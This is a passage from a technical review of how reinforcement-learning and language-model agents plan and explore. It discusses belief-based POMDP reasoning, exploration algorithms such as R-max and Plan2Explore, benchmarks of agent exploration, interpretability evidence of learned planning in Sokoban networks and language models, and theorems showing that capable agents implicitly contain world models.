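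4ᵏ / (4ᵏ + 1)

which gives 0.8 for k = 1 and 0.94 for k = 2. An agent that stores k has exactly the same information about the exit as a planner that updates its belief. It doesn't need the formula or the reliability of the signal, because it only has to go left if k is positive and right if k is negative.

Such a rule is hard to find. A network trained on reward has to learn that a signal at S affects a reward five moves later, and the gap can be much longer in an hour-long task. A planner can derive the rule from its model, and Kaelbling and colleagues show that some POMDP solutions can be turned into controllers with finite memory.

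Patsantzis's own controllers also rely on memory. Their rules use information from only the four neighbouring cells, but the program that runs them keeps a stack of untried alternatives and, in open areas, a map of where the agent has been. One version returns the agent to an earlier position without making it travel back, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot. As Patsantzis says, these controllers cope without a full view of the environment, but much of that ability comes from the stack and the map, which a planner could also use.

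### Why an unfamiliar environment hides something

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains that a new environment is only partly observable to an agent, even if its sensors report the full state, because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Patsantzis links this problem to a controller's failure in a maze whose exit has moved.

One example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map of its training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo, the map still shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot may misread it. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

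Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a POMDP:

1. After training, the agent has a probability for each environment that is consistent with its experience.
2. At the start of each run, chance picks one of these environments according to those probabilities.
3. The full state consists of that environment and the agent's situation within it, but the agent observes only its situation.

If the agent starts with the correct probability for each possible environment, a policy's average score in this POMDP equals its expected score in the new environment. The best policy generally needs memory, because the results of earlier actions are clues to which environment the agent is in. It may also include actions that would be wrong in every possible environment. For example, going back to S to check the signal wastes time whether the exit is on the left or the right, but it is the best choice for an agent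 that doesn't know which side the exit is on.

The team demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothes. An agent guessed the item in each picture until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. They trained DQN on a fixed set of pictures. When it misjudged a new picture, it repeated its wrong answer at every step. Two modified versions matched DQN on the training pictures and did better on new ones. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

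Suppose the agent gives a new picture an 80% chance of being a shirt and a 20% chance of being a coat. An agent with memory can say "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat", which takes 1.2 guesses on average. An agent that always says "shirt" never finishes if the picture is a coat, which happens one time in five. An agent without memory does best by saying "shirt" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third, which takes 1.8 guesses on average. This two-to-one ratio is the ratio of the square roots of the probabilities.

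For larger tasks, Ghosh and colleagues proposed LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for differing from one another. The combined policy favours any action to which at least one of the four gives a high probability. They tested LEEP on four video games from the Procgen benchmark, in which a program generates the levels, using 200 levels for training and new ones for testing. LEEP did better than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, in three of the games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's performance on new levels fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it had started with, while LEEP's did not.

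LEEP is a rough approximation because it uses four policies to represent all the environments the agent might face. The combined policy can spread probability across several actions when the four disagree, but it has no memory, so it can't rule out an action that has just failed.

A planner could in principle solve the POMDP itself. If the new environment is one of a finite list with known probabilities, and the agent can observe its state within that environment, Fijalkow and colleagues can approximate the highest probability of reaching a goal. But a robot entering an unfamiliar building has no such list, and Ghosh and colleagues consider it difficult even to learn a set of plausible models when the observations are images.

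### Models of only what the agent does

How many beliefs an agent can reach depends partly on its behaviour. An agent that can wait at S for any number of signals can reach infinitely many, one for each value of k, but an agent that waits for at most two can reach only five: 0.06, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, show how large this difference can be. In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. The agent can hold the bit fixed or reset it to a random value. A model that predicts the results of any sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because each hold provides more evidence about the bit and can produce a new belief.

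They then connect the environment to a controller with three memory states, which never holds the bit more than twice before resetting it. A model that covers only the sequences this controller can produce needs six states. Five represent situations that occur, and the sixth marks any action the controller would never take at that point. Once the model enters the sixth state, it stays there and makes no further predictions about the bit.

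A small model can therefore predict an agent's experience perfectly without modelling the whole environment. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact representation learned from an agent's own runs may be restricted in this way. It can predict what will happen if the agent carries on as before, but a planner also has to compare the agent's usual actions with others it might take. If an agent has only ever used one or two signals at S, it can't use its restricted model to work out whether waiting for a third would be worthwhile.

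## Exploring an unknown environment

An agent can fill a gap in its model only by trying actions whose results it doesn't know. This kind of search takes more effort than planning because the agent has to carry out every step.

### Moves that can't be taken back

Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguish planning from acting by the type of access to the transition function. A planner has reversible access, which they define as a model, so it can query any action in any state, in any order. An acting agent has irreversible access, so it must take each action from the state where the last one left it. At most, it may be able to reset to a starting state, as when a video game restarts.

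Breadth-first search relies heavily on the freedom to switch between branches. In the maze, it looks at L1, R1, L2 and R2 in that order, and a planner can switch between the arms without making any moves. An agent that walked to the cells in that order would keep crossing the junction, so it would reach L2 after nine moves and R2 after 13.

Walking to the end of one arm before trying the other takes fewer moves. Suppose the exit is equally likely to be at L2 or R2, and the agent has no map or signal. It needs five moves if it picks the correct arm first and nine if it doesn't, so it needs seven on average. An agent with a map always needs five. With ten arms of the same length, an agent without a map would need 23 moves on average, while an agent with one would still need five.

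These figures are for an agent that can walk back, but some actions can't be undone. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach. The robot can't retrieve the object, so a person has to reset the scene. A planner can simulate the push, see the result and try something else.

### A planner and a controller in the same mazes

Patsantzis gave the same navigation problems to a planner with a complete map (the solver) and a controller without one. Both came from Meta-Interpretive Learning, a method that constructs logic programs from examples and background knowledge.

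Patsantzis supplied the effects of the four moves as part of the solver's background knowledge, such as that a step to the right increases the x-coordinate by one. The background knowledge also included two rule templates. One allows a single action to solve a problem, and the other allows an action followed by a solution to whatever remains. From one example, a map with only four passable cells, the learning program produced eight rules, two for each direction. Because the second template refers to itself, the solver learned to chain moves into routes of any length.

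The controller had to learn which moves to try for each observation. There are 15 possible observations, because each of the four neighbouring cells can be open or blocked and Patsantzis left out the case where all four are blocked. Patsantzis made a 3 × 3 map for each observation, ran the solver on all 15, and trained the controller on the solutions. When the agent reaches a dead end, one version of the program that runs the rules makes it retrace its steps to the last position with an untried move, and another resets it to that position.

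Patsantzis tested the agents on 100 mazes of 100 × 100 cells, and on 500 problems set on 20 × 20 maps of lakes with islands:

| Agent | Mazes solved | Average steps | Lake problems solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver with a full map | 100% | 816 | 100% | 11 |
| Controller that retraces its steps | 100% | 3,943 | 100% | 133 |
| Controller that resets its position | 100% | 816 | 92% | 70 |

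The backtracking controller took nearly five times as many steps as the solver in the mazes and about twelve times as many on the lakes. In the mazes, almost four fifths of its moves were into or back out of dead ends. The gap mostly measures the value of having a map, since the solver couldn't have planned a route without one.

The controller that resets its position matched the solver's 816 steps without a map because the program drops abandoned moves from its record when it resets the agent. The test mazes have no loops, so the remaining moves form the only route from start to exit that doesn't double back. The agent still had to try the other moves in the simulator. Patsantzis remarks that the controller essentially "plans, without a model", but by Moerland and colleagues' definition the simulator was its model, because the program could return to an earlier state and query it again.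 For a robot, 3,943 is the more realistic figure.

In the open areas of the lake maps, the controller's rules can send the agent round in circles indefinitely. To prevent this, the program keeps a map in such areas and uses it to bar the agent from cells it has already visited, except when it is retracing its steps. The version that resets still tried long, spiralling paths and ran out of time on 8% of the problems. Building the map requires knowing how each move changes the agent's position, the same knowledge that Patsantzis gave the solver.

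Retracing also requires a list of which move undoes which. Patsantzis argues that this list doesn't make the controller model-based, since it belongs to the controller and doesn't depend on the environment. This is a reasonable defence of calling the rules model-free. But the complete agent on the lake maps remembers the layout and has information about the effects of its moves, so "model-free" doesn't describe it well.

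An agent that builds a map might as well plan with it. Many robots do so by frontier-based exploration, and *ForagerSim* (2026) describes a typical program:

1. It uses the robot's sensor readings to mark half-metre cells as free or occupied, and leaves the rest unknown.
2. It finds the frontiers, which are free cells next to unknown ones, and ignores clusters of fewer than five.
3. It picks the nearest cluster and plans a route there through free cells.
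4. It sends the robot along the route, updates the map and repeats the process.

On a lake map, this robot could take a shortcut to the next unexplored area instead of retracing a winding path. A maze without loops has no shortcuts, so planning would save less travel.

*MAPLE* (2026) describes a robot that also predicts what the unknown area might look like. It considers several plausible completions of the map when it chooses a frontier. More accurate predictions did not necessarily make exploration more efficient, because efficiency also depended on how the robot used the predictions to choose a frontier.

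### Random moves and bonuses for novelty

Agents that learn from reward often explore by acting at random. The usual method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest value. Until the agent finds its first reward, it has no useful values to follow. In the maze, an agent that chooses among the four moves with equal probability takes 76 moves on average to reach L2, counting moves into walls.

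The worst case is far slower. Suppose a corridor has n steps, and in each cell one of two actions leads forward while the other sends the agent back to the start. An agent that acts at random needs

2^(n+1) − 2

moves on average to reach the end. This is 2,046 moves for ten steps and about 2.1 million for twenty. If the wrong action sent the agent back by only one cell, twenty steps would take 420 moves on average. An agent that remembered every wrong action and never repeated one would need at most 230, even if each mistake sent it back to the start.

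In the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018) call ε-greedy a shallow method because the agent decides separately at each step whether to explore. The agent can therefore take one step towards somewhere new and undo it with the next. Deep exploration means committing to a sequence of actions that leads somewhere interesting.

One way to encourage deeper exploration is to pay the agent a bonus for novelty:

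total reward = reward from the environment + η × bonus

Here η sets the weight of the bonus. A common bonus is proportional to 1/(1 + N(s,a)), where N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. The bonus for the tenth attempt is then a tenth of the bonus for the first. Another bonus grows with the square root of the time since the agent last tried the action. It encourages the agent to recheck old places, which helps if the exit sometimes moves.

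Counting doesn't work directly with camera images, since an agent may never see exactly the same image twice. Some agents instead estimate how familiar an image is, while others earn a bonus when their predictions are wrong. The second kind can get stuck in front of a television showing random images, because its predictions never improve.

A bonus also has to affect the agent's choices far from where the agent earned it. With one-step updates, its effect spreads back to earlier states as slowly as the exit's reward did in the Q-learning example, so the agent may discover a new region and then fail to return to it. A program called Go-Explore avoids this by resetting the agent directly to a promising state it has already visited, which again requires an environment that allows this.

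Moerland and colleagues' survey classifies all these bonuses as model-based exploration, partly because an agent can get the counts from a table of observed transitions. But a count records only how often the agent tried an action, so an agent that stores only counts and values can't predict where an action will lead and has no model to plan with.

### Planning towards the unknown

A model lets an agent work out how to reach places it hasn't explored. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's algorithm E3, short for "explicit explore or exploit", divides states into known and unknown. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, the state becomes known. From a known state, the agent computes one plan for collecting reward among the known states and another for reaching an unknown state. It follows the first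 plan if it is good enough and the second otherwise.

R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, uses a single plan both to explore and to collect reward. Until the agent has tried an action in a state a set number of times, the agent's model predicts that the action will lead to the highest possible reward. The agent then follows the plan with the highest predicted value. It collects a lot of reward if the prediction is right and learns something about the environment if it is wrong.

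In a deterministic maze, trying an action once is enough to learn its result. Suppose the agent can see which neighbouring cells are open. At J, both arms look equally good, so it might go left. If there is no exit at L2, the closest promising action is back at J, so the agent plans a route there and into the other arm. It finds the exit after nine moves in total. In the corridor that sends the agent back to the start, the same method needs at most 230 moves, as given above, while random actions need about 2.1 million.

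Both algorithms have been proved to behave almost optimally, with high probability, after a number of steps that grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of states, the number of actions and how far ahead rewards matter. Systematic optimism makes this possible, and it doesn't require a model. The variant of Q-learning that Strehl and colleagues analysed also has a polynomial guarantee. It starts with every action value as high as possible and lowers the values as evidence comes in.

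Optimism about untried actions is risky when mistakes are permanent. A robot running R-max would treat an untried move at the top of a staircase as potentially excellent and eventually try it. The usual form of the guarantee wouldn't protect the robot, because it compares the robot's behaviour with the best possible from its current state, even if it has already fallen down the stairs. *When to Ask for Help* describes an agent that can call on a person to reset the environment, and measures success partly by how rarely the agent has to do so.

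Trying every action in every state is also impossible when the states are images. Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses disagreement between predictions instead:

1. The agent learns a model of its environment from images.
2. Several small networks each predict the next internal state of that model.
3. Strong disagreement between the networks suggests that the agent has little experience of the situation.
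4. The agent trains an exploration policy inside the model to reach situations where it expects disagreement.

The agent can therefore aim for places it expects to be informative before it has visited them. A television showing random images is less likely to trap it, because with enough data the networks should all learn to predict roughly the same average picture. Plan2Explore first explored simulated control tasks without any reward. It then used its model to learn to perform the tasks, without further experience of the environment. It outperformed earlier methods that explored without a reward, and came close to Dreamer, an agent that had received the task's reward throughout.

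Planning doesn't guarantee deep exploration. Moerland and colleagues warn in their survey that an agent can keep changing its target if it plans a long route but replans after every step. It may then hesitate between two unexplored places, much as a shallow explorer would.

### Exploration by language models

Language-model agents usually don't run any of these algorithms. The harness adds each new observation to the model's input, and the model chooses the next action. How well the agent explores depends largely on what the model learned in training and on what the harness helps it remember.

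In early 2026, leading models explored worse than very simple programs. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had them search for the highest reward in a tree where the branches that looked best at first soon leveled off. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found 58% of the maximum reward. A program that chose queries at random, favoring branches that had done well so far, found 94%. GPT-5 came closer to similarly simple programs on the other two tasks, but the models generally settled on a mediocre solution too early. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent attempts improved the models' results, although the team proved that this can't help an optimal explorer on these tasks.

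Models show a similar weakness when they explore a building. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to look around three simulated rooms and then answer questions about the layout. A scripted explorer, which turned to look in all directions at each location, needed about nine steps. The models averaged between 14 and 20. GPT-5.2 scored 57% when it answered from the script's observations and 46% when it explored for itself. It often went through a newly found door before it had finished looking around the room it was in. People took about ten steps and scored 96%.

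Part of the difficulty is keeping track of what the agent has already explored. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, Potapov (2026) tested models in small mazes they could not see, where they had to find a key, a treasure and an exit while hidden rivers and pits could move them elsewhere. In mazes of 5 × 4 cells, the smaller models did no better than a random walk, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 30% of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 40%. When the models wrote notes about their position and plans before every move, these figures rose to 60% and 70%, though Potapov made only a few runs. The notes helped the models track their position and what they had explored, much as the map helped Patsantzis's controller on the lakes.

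Training that rewards only finished tasks can make exploration worse. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let models explore three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps without a task, and measured the share of important places, objects and facts each model found. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B found 28.5%. After training on task success alone, Qwen3-4B found 18.8%.

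Ye and colleagues then mixed in training runs that rewarded discoveries. This raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on tasks to 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after task-only training. When the model could explore first, its success rate was 79.5%. Exploring first had lowered the untrained model's success rate from 23.4% to 21.2%, probably because its notes were incomplete or misleading. When Opus 4.5 explored instead and passed its notes to the untrained Qwen3-4B, the success rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. Exploring first therefore helps only if the agent explores well enough.

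Agents can also have the information needed for a better move and not act on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three open models in a 5 × 5 grid where each model could see only the neighbouring cells. The models often went back and forth between the same places. Luo and colleagues trained a simple readout to identify the best move from a model's internal activity, where "best" assumed that unseen cells were free, much as an optimistic planner would. In 34% to 58% of the situations tested, the readout identified the best move but the model preferred a worse one.

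Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this more directly by planting complete solutions in the agents' environments. On a set of command-line tasks, the agents found the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. On another benchmark, they saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution in more than 90% of attempts but used it in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity. Some agents may also have avoided the planted solutions because using them looked like cheating, which would make these figures a poor measure of how they treat ordinary discoveries.

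Results from October 2026 are more favourable, although some models still tend to repeat what already works. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave models noisy measurements and a limited number of tests. Three models used too many tests on options they had already measured, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) compares agents with people on 20 new text games whose rules the players had to discover. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. (ARC-AGI-3 also tests agents in unfamiliar environments, but it requires them to interpret images.) Players could apply what they learned in one round to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average score of 61.0 and an average peak of 80.1. The best human player in each game, out of 21 to 30 participants, averaged 53.5, with a peak of 84.3. Opus 5.5 was therefore more consistent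 than the best players, but its peak was lower. It was still higher than the average peak of the top five players, which was 75.1.

The strongest human players also varied their strategies more than the agents did. In games that stayed the same from round to round, the average similarity between their action sequences in successive rounds was 0.54, compared with 0.66 for the agents. After a round that went worse than the one before, these players set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

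In one of the games, the agent combines ingredients to make valuable gems. After several failures, an agent using Claude Opus 5 concluded that better gems were impossible and kept repeating the recipes it knew. In another run, a program that rewrites the agent's instructions between rounds turned one failed combination into a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. The R-max algorithm, by contrast, treats an action as promising until the agent has tried it. With Kimi K3, keeping the full record of earlier rounds worked better than five alternatives, four of which condensed the record into lessons, rules or workflows. A full record lets the agent check which combinations it has tried.

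## Planning inside agents trained without a model

Language models and agents that learned their policies from reward alone explore and act without being given a planning algorithm, but they may still plan. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside a neural network, and the network might learn to predict and compare futures as one way to get more reward. Researchers have looked for such planning in agents' behaviour and inside their networks. A theorem published in 2025 instead concerns what can be inferred about an environment from an agent's choices.

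### A network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a good game in which to look for planning because the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used a policy-gradient method to train a neural network to play the game. The network never received the rules and had no built-in search procedure.

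The network, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory with the same layout as the puzzle. Each square has its own list of numbers, which the network updates mainly from the numbers in that square and its neighbours. The version that worked best overall runs through three layers of updates in order, three times before each move. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished calculation.

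The team compared DRC with other networks on new levels after a billion steps of training:

| Network | Planning structure in its design | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep image network | None | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates futures with a model | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid layout | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Imitates tree search | 57% |
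| VIN | Imitates value iteration | 56% |

The three designs that imitate planning all did worse than DRC and the two image networks. The grid layout helped, since a similar recurrent network without it solved only 74%. The layout also suits planning, because value iteration similarly computes each cell's value from its neighbours.

Guez and colleagues define planning by behaviour. They ask what one should say about a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, since a definition that requires explicit look-ahead would deny that it plans. They look for three signs instead:

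- **Generalisation.** DRC trained on levels with four boxes. With seven boxes its success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 34% for I2A.
- **Learning from little data.** After training on only 10,000 levels, DRC did 6.5% worse on new levels than on those it had practised. The gap for a smaller version was 33.5%.
- **Use of extra thinking time.** Making DRC wait for up to ten steps before its first move raised its success rate on harder levels by about 5%.

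The most interesting result is that the agent benefits from waiting. The puzzle doesn't change while it waits, so a policy that depended only on the current observation would gain nothing. Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels when it had enough time. A deeper version of DRC solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% in ten hours.

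### Finding the plans

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent plans, because a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same three signs. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a DRC network trained on 8 × 8 levels. They count an agent as planning, with or without a separate model, if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

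The team looked for plans using linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and from which side. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it was unlikely to have worked out the solution itself. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the puzzle, which suggests that the network had already computed its future moves.

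When the predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network began with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The evidence that the network evaluates plans comes mostly from such examples, so it is the weakest part of the case for planning. However, the probes' predictions also became more accurate when the agent had to wait for five steps, as expected if the network was improving its plan.

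The team then changed the agent's plans in levels they had built with a short route and a long one. They first confirmed that the agent normally took the short route, then edited the network's memory to represent that route as one the agent would never use and the start of the long route as its next direction. Edits at the network's last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of a similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

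Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how another DRC network builds its plans. Of the 96 numbers it stores for each square, 59 represent future movements. A high value in one of them might mean "a box on this square will go right". The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It marks possible movements next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
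2. Small sets of weights extend each route by a square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can grow.
4. Where routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The weights in step 2 encode how each action changes a position, so Taufeeque and colleagues call them part of a learned transition model. In the maze, similar weights for "up" would link S to C1, C1 to C2 and C2 to J. The negative values add the information about walls that these weights lack.

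Erasing what the 59 movement numbers had stored from earlier steps cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but the team used their explanation to get it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same kind of weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

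This is good evidence that an agent can learn to plan from reward alone. The DRC agent looks ahead when it chooses a move, though it learned without a model and nobody programmed it to look ahead. But its planning is specialised. The weights it uses to build routes are tied to boxes and targets, whereas a programmer can give value iteration a new goal by changing one reward. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

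### Words that a language model has in mind

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked whether a model can settle on a later word before it writes the words leading up to it. They call this latent planning, and require an internal representation of the later word that does two things:

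- It causes the model to produce that word later, which they call forward planning.
- It causes the model to choose earlier words that fit, which they call backward planning.

A language model's later words may be predictable from its internal activity even if it isn't planning. For example, a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but has no need to plan.

The simplest test uses "a" and "an". A language model that has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" must pick the article before it names the profession, and "an" is correct only because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the models in between improved with size.

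The team found patterns of activity inside the models that represent the planned word, such as "accountant". Switching these patterns off made correct uses of "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold made "an" more likely where a model had wrongly preferred "a", even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Neither change made much difference when "a" was correct, probably because the models choose "a" by default.

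Writing rhyming couplets requires planning further ahead. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a first line ending in "grab it", represented "rabbit" before it wrote the second line and built the line around that word. Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. The largest Qwen-3 model rhymed about 60% of the time and showed some forward planning. When they replaced its representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line with one of a different rhyme, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

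However, the models did little to prepare the rest of the line for the new rhyme. The team removed the last word from lines written with and without the replacement, then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce that rhyme in either line. The models generally wrote most of the line first and retrieved the rhyme near the end. Larger models sometimes planned a short phrase, such as "in the night".

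In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning for rhymes and answers in 23 open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. Changing a model's activity at a single token near the end of the first line of a couplet was usually enough to change the rhyme of the second. To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance.

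These findings are compatible because the tests used different standards. Maar and colleagues' deletion test detects any tendency towards the rhyme, some of which could come from the first line's theme carrying over into the second. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether changing the plan made the model write a line that suited the new rhyme better. Small models appear to anticipate a rhyme, but there is little evidence that they compose a whole line to reach it.

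### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Studies of particular networks can show that an agent has learned a model, but not that it had to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents of a certain kind must have learned one, whatever their design or training. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
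- The agent sees the full state. Given the same history and goal, it always chooses the same action.
- A goal is a series of up to n sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. The number n is the goal's depth.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. With δ = 0.1, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one succeeds at least 72% of the time.

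The proof shows how to question such an agent with either-or goals. Suppose the floor of the maze is slippery at S, so that "up" works with probability 0.9, and runs no longer end at L2. An observer who doesn't know this probability can give the agent, at S, a choice between two goals:

- Move left, then try "up" from S ten times and succeed **at most** k times.
- Move right, then try "up" from S ten times and succeed **more than** k times.

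If the agent moves left or right at S, it bumps into a wall, so its first move only shows which goal it has picked. It can't influence how many attempts succeed, so it should pick the more probable goal. With k = 8, the chance of more than eight successes is 74%, so a good agent moves right. With k = 9, all ten attempts would have to succeed, and the chance of that is only 35%, so it moves left. The switch at nine out of ten gives an estimate of 0.9 for P(C1|S,up). The observer can get this estimate from the agent's first move for each k, without watching any attempts.

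Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces a complete model. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first move adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. The bound behaves as follows:

| True probability P | δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
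| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.002 |
| 0 or 1 | any below 1 | any above 1 | 0 |

A depth of 501 corresponds to 250 attempts. An observer counting successes in 250 real attempts would typically be wrong by about 0.032, so questioning the agent can be about as informative as running the experiment. Even an agent that falls up to 90% short of the best possible success rate reveals a lot if it can handle long goals. Rare events are an exception. When P is 0.001, the error can be twice P, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition. In the original maze, where every probability is 0 or 1, the agent's choices would reveal the exact map.

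Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then queried them with increasingly long goals. The average error fell from 0.171, for the least trained agents and the shortest goals, to 0.031. For agents trained on only 500 steps, longer goals reduced the error only slightly, from 0.171 to 0.155.

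Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption, so the procedure can work even when the guarantee doesn't apply. But these agents had explicit models and planned with them, so although the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, it doesn't show that an agent trained without a model has one.

The result depends on goals that take more than one move. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at single-move goals without its choices placing any limit on the transition probabilities. To get from S to C1 in one move, the agent only has to know that "up" is the action most likely to work. It would make the same choice whether "up" worked 90% of the time or 10%.

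### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The extension requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals would always achieve at least half the best success rate while revealing nothing. The bound is also looser, at 0.046 instead of 0.033 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 250 attempts.

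Cifuentes also shows that the observer can ask simpler questions. The original proof uses goals that allow a huge number of sequences of successes and failures, but a choice between two particular sequences can work just as well. For example, the observer can ask a perfect agent to choose between one slip at S and a run of successful moves. A slip has probability 0.1, while 21 successes in a row have probability 0.109 and 22 in a row have 0.098. The agent therefore switches from the run to the slip when the run reaches 22 moves, and the observer can infer that P is between about 0.897 and 0.901.

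The same bound for random choices holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if all states look identical. This is possible, despite the difficulty of acting on partial information, because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually return to S and try "up" again. Only the first choice requires any knowledge. The goals also refer to the true state, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has.

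Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. When all states look the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so the agent's choices can't reveal them. The extension therefore provides little information about robots that have to navigate with poor sensors.

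### Is there a path without a model?

Richens and colleagues conclude that no "model-free path" leads to general agents, contrary to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations of the world. They argue that this removes a major reason for avoiding models, since a general agent has to learn one anyway.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the proof of their theorem shows that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A reactive controller could satisfy the theorem by looking up actions in an enormous table that lists the best action for every history and every goal in the maze. An observer could recover the transition function by querying this agent, even though the agent never predicts anything.

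The theorem also allows for learning without a model, because it applies to the finished policy, which could have come from a policy-gradient method like the one that trained DRC. But an agent that can pursue many long goals must still learn roughly as much information as an accurate model contains. Whether a separate model makes this easier is an empirical question, and the comparisons on Atari games and simulated robots had mixed results.

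Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the assumption that an agent is good at every goal. They prove that for any imperfect agent without memory, and any δ below 1, there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, at which the agent does worse than δ allows. One weakness can therefore make the guarantee meaningless, even if it has no bearing on the tasks the agent performs. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because Richens and colleagues fix the maximum depth in advance, and their proof uses only a small set of goals for each transition.

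Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, concentrating on the steps on which a task depends, such as logging in to a website. Their error bound is

(1/(1 − 2δ)) × [ 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ]

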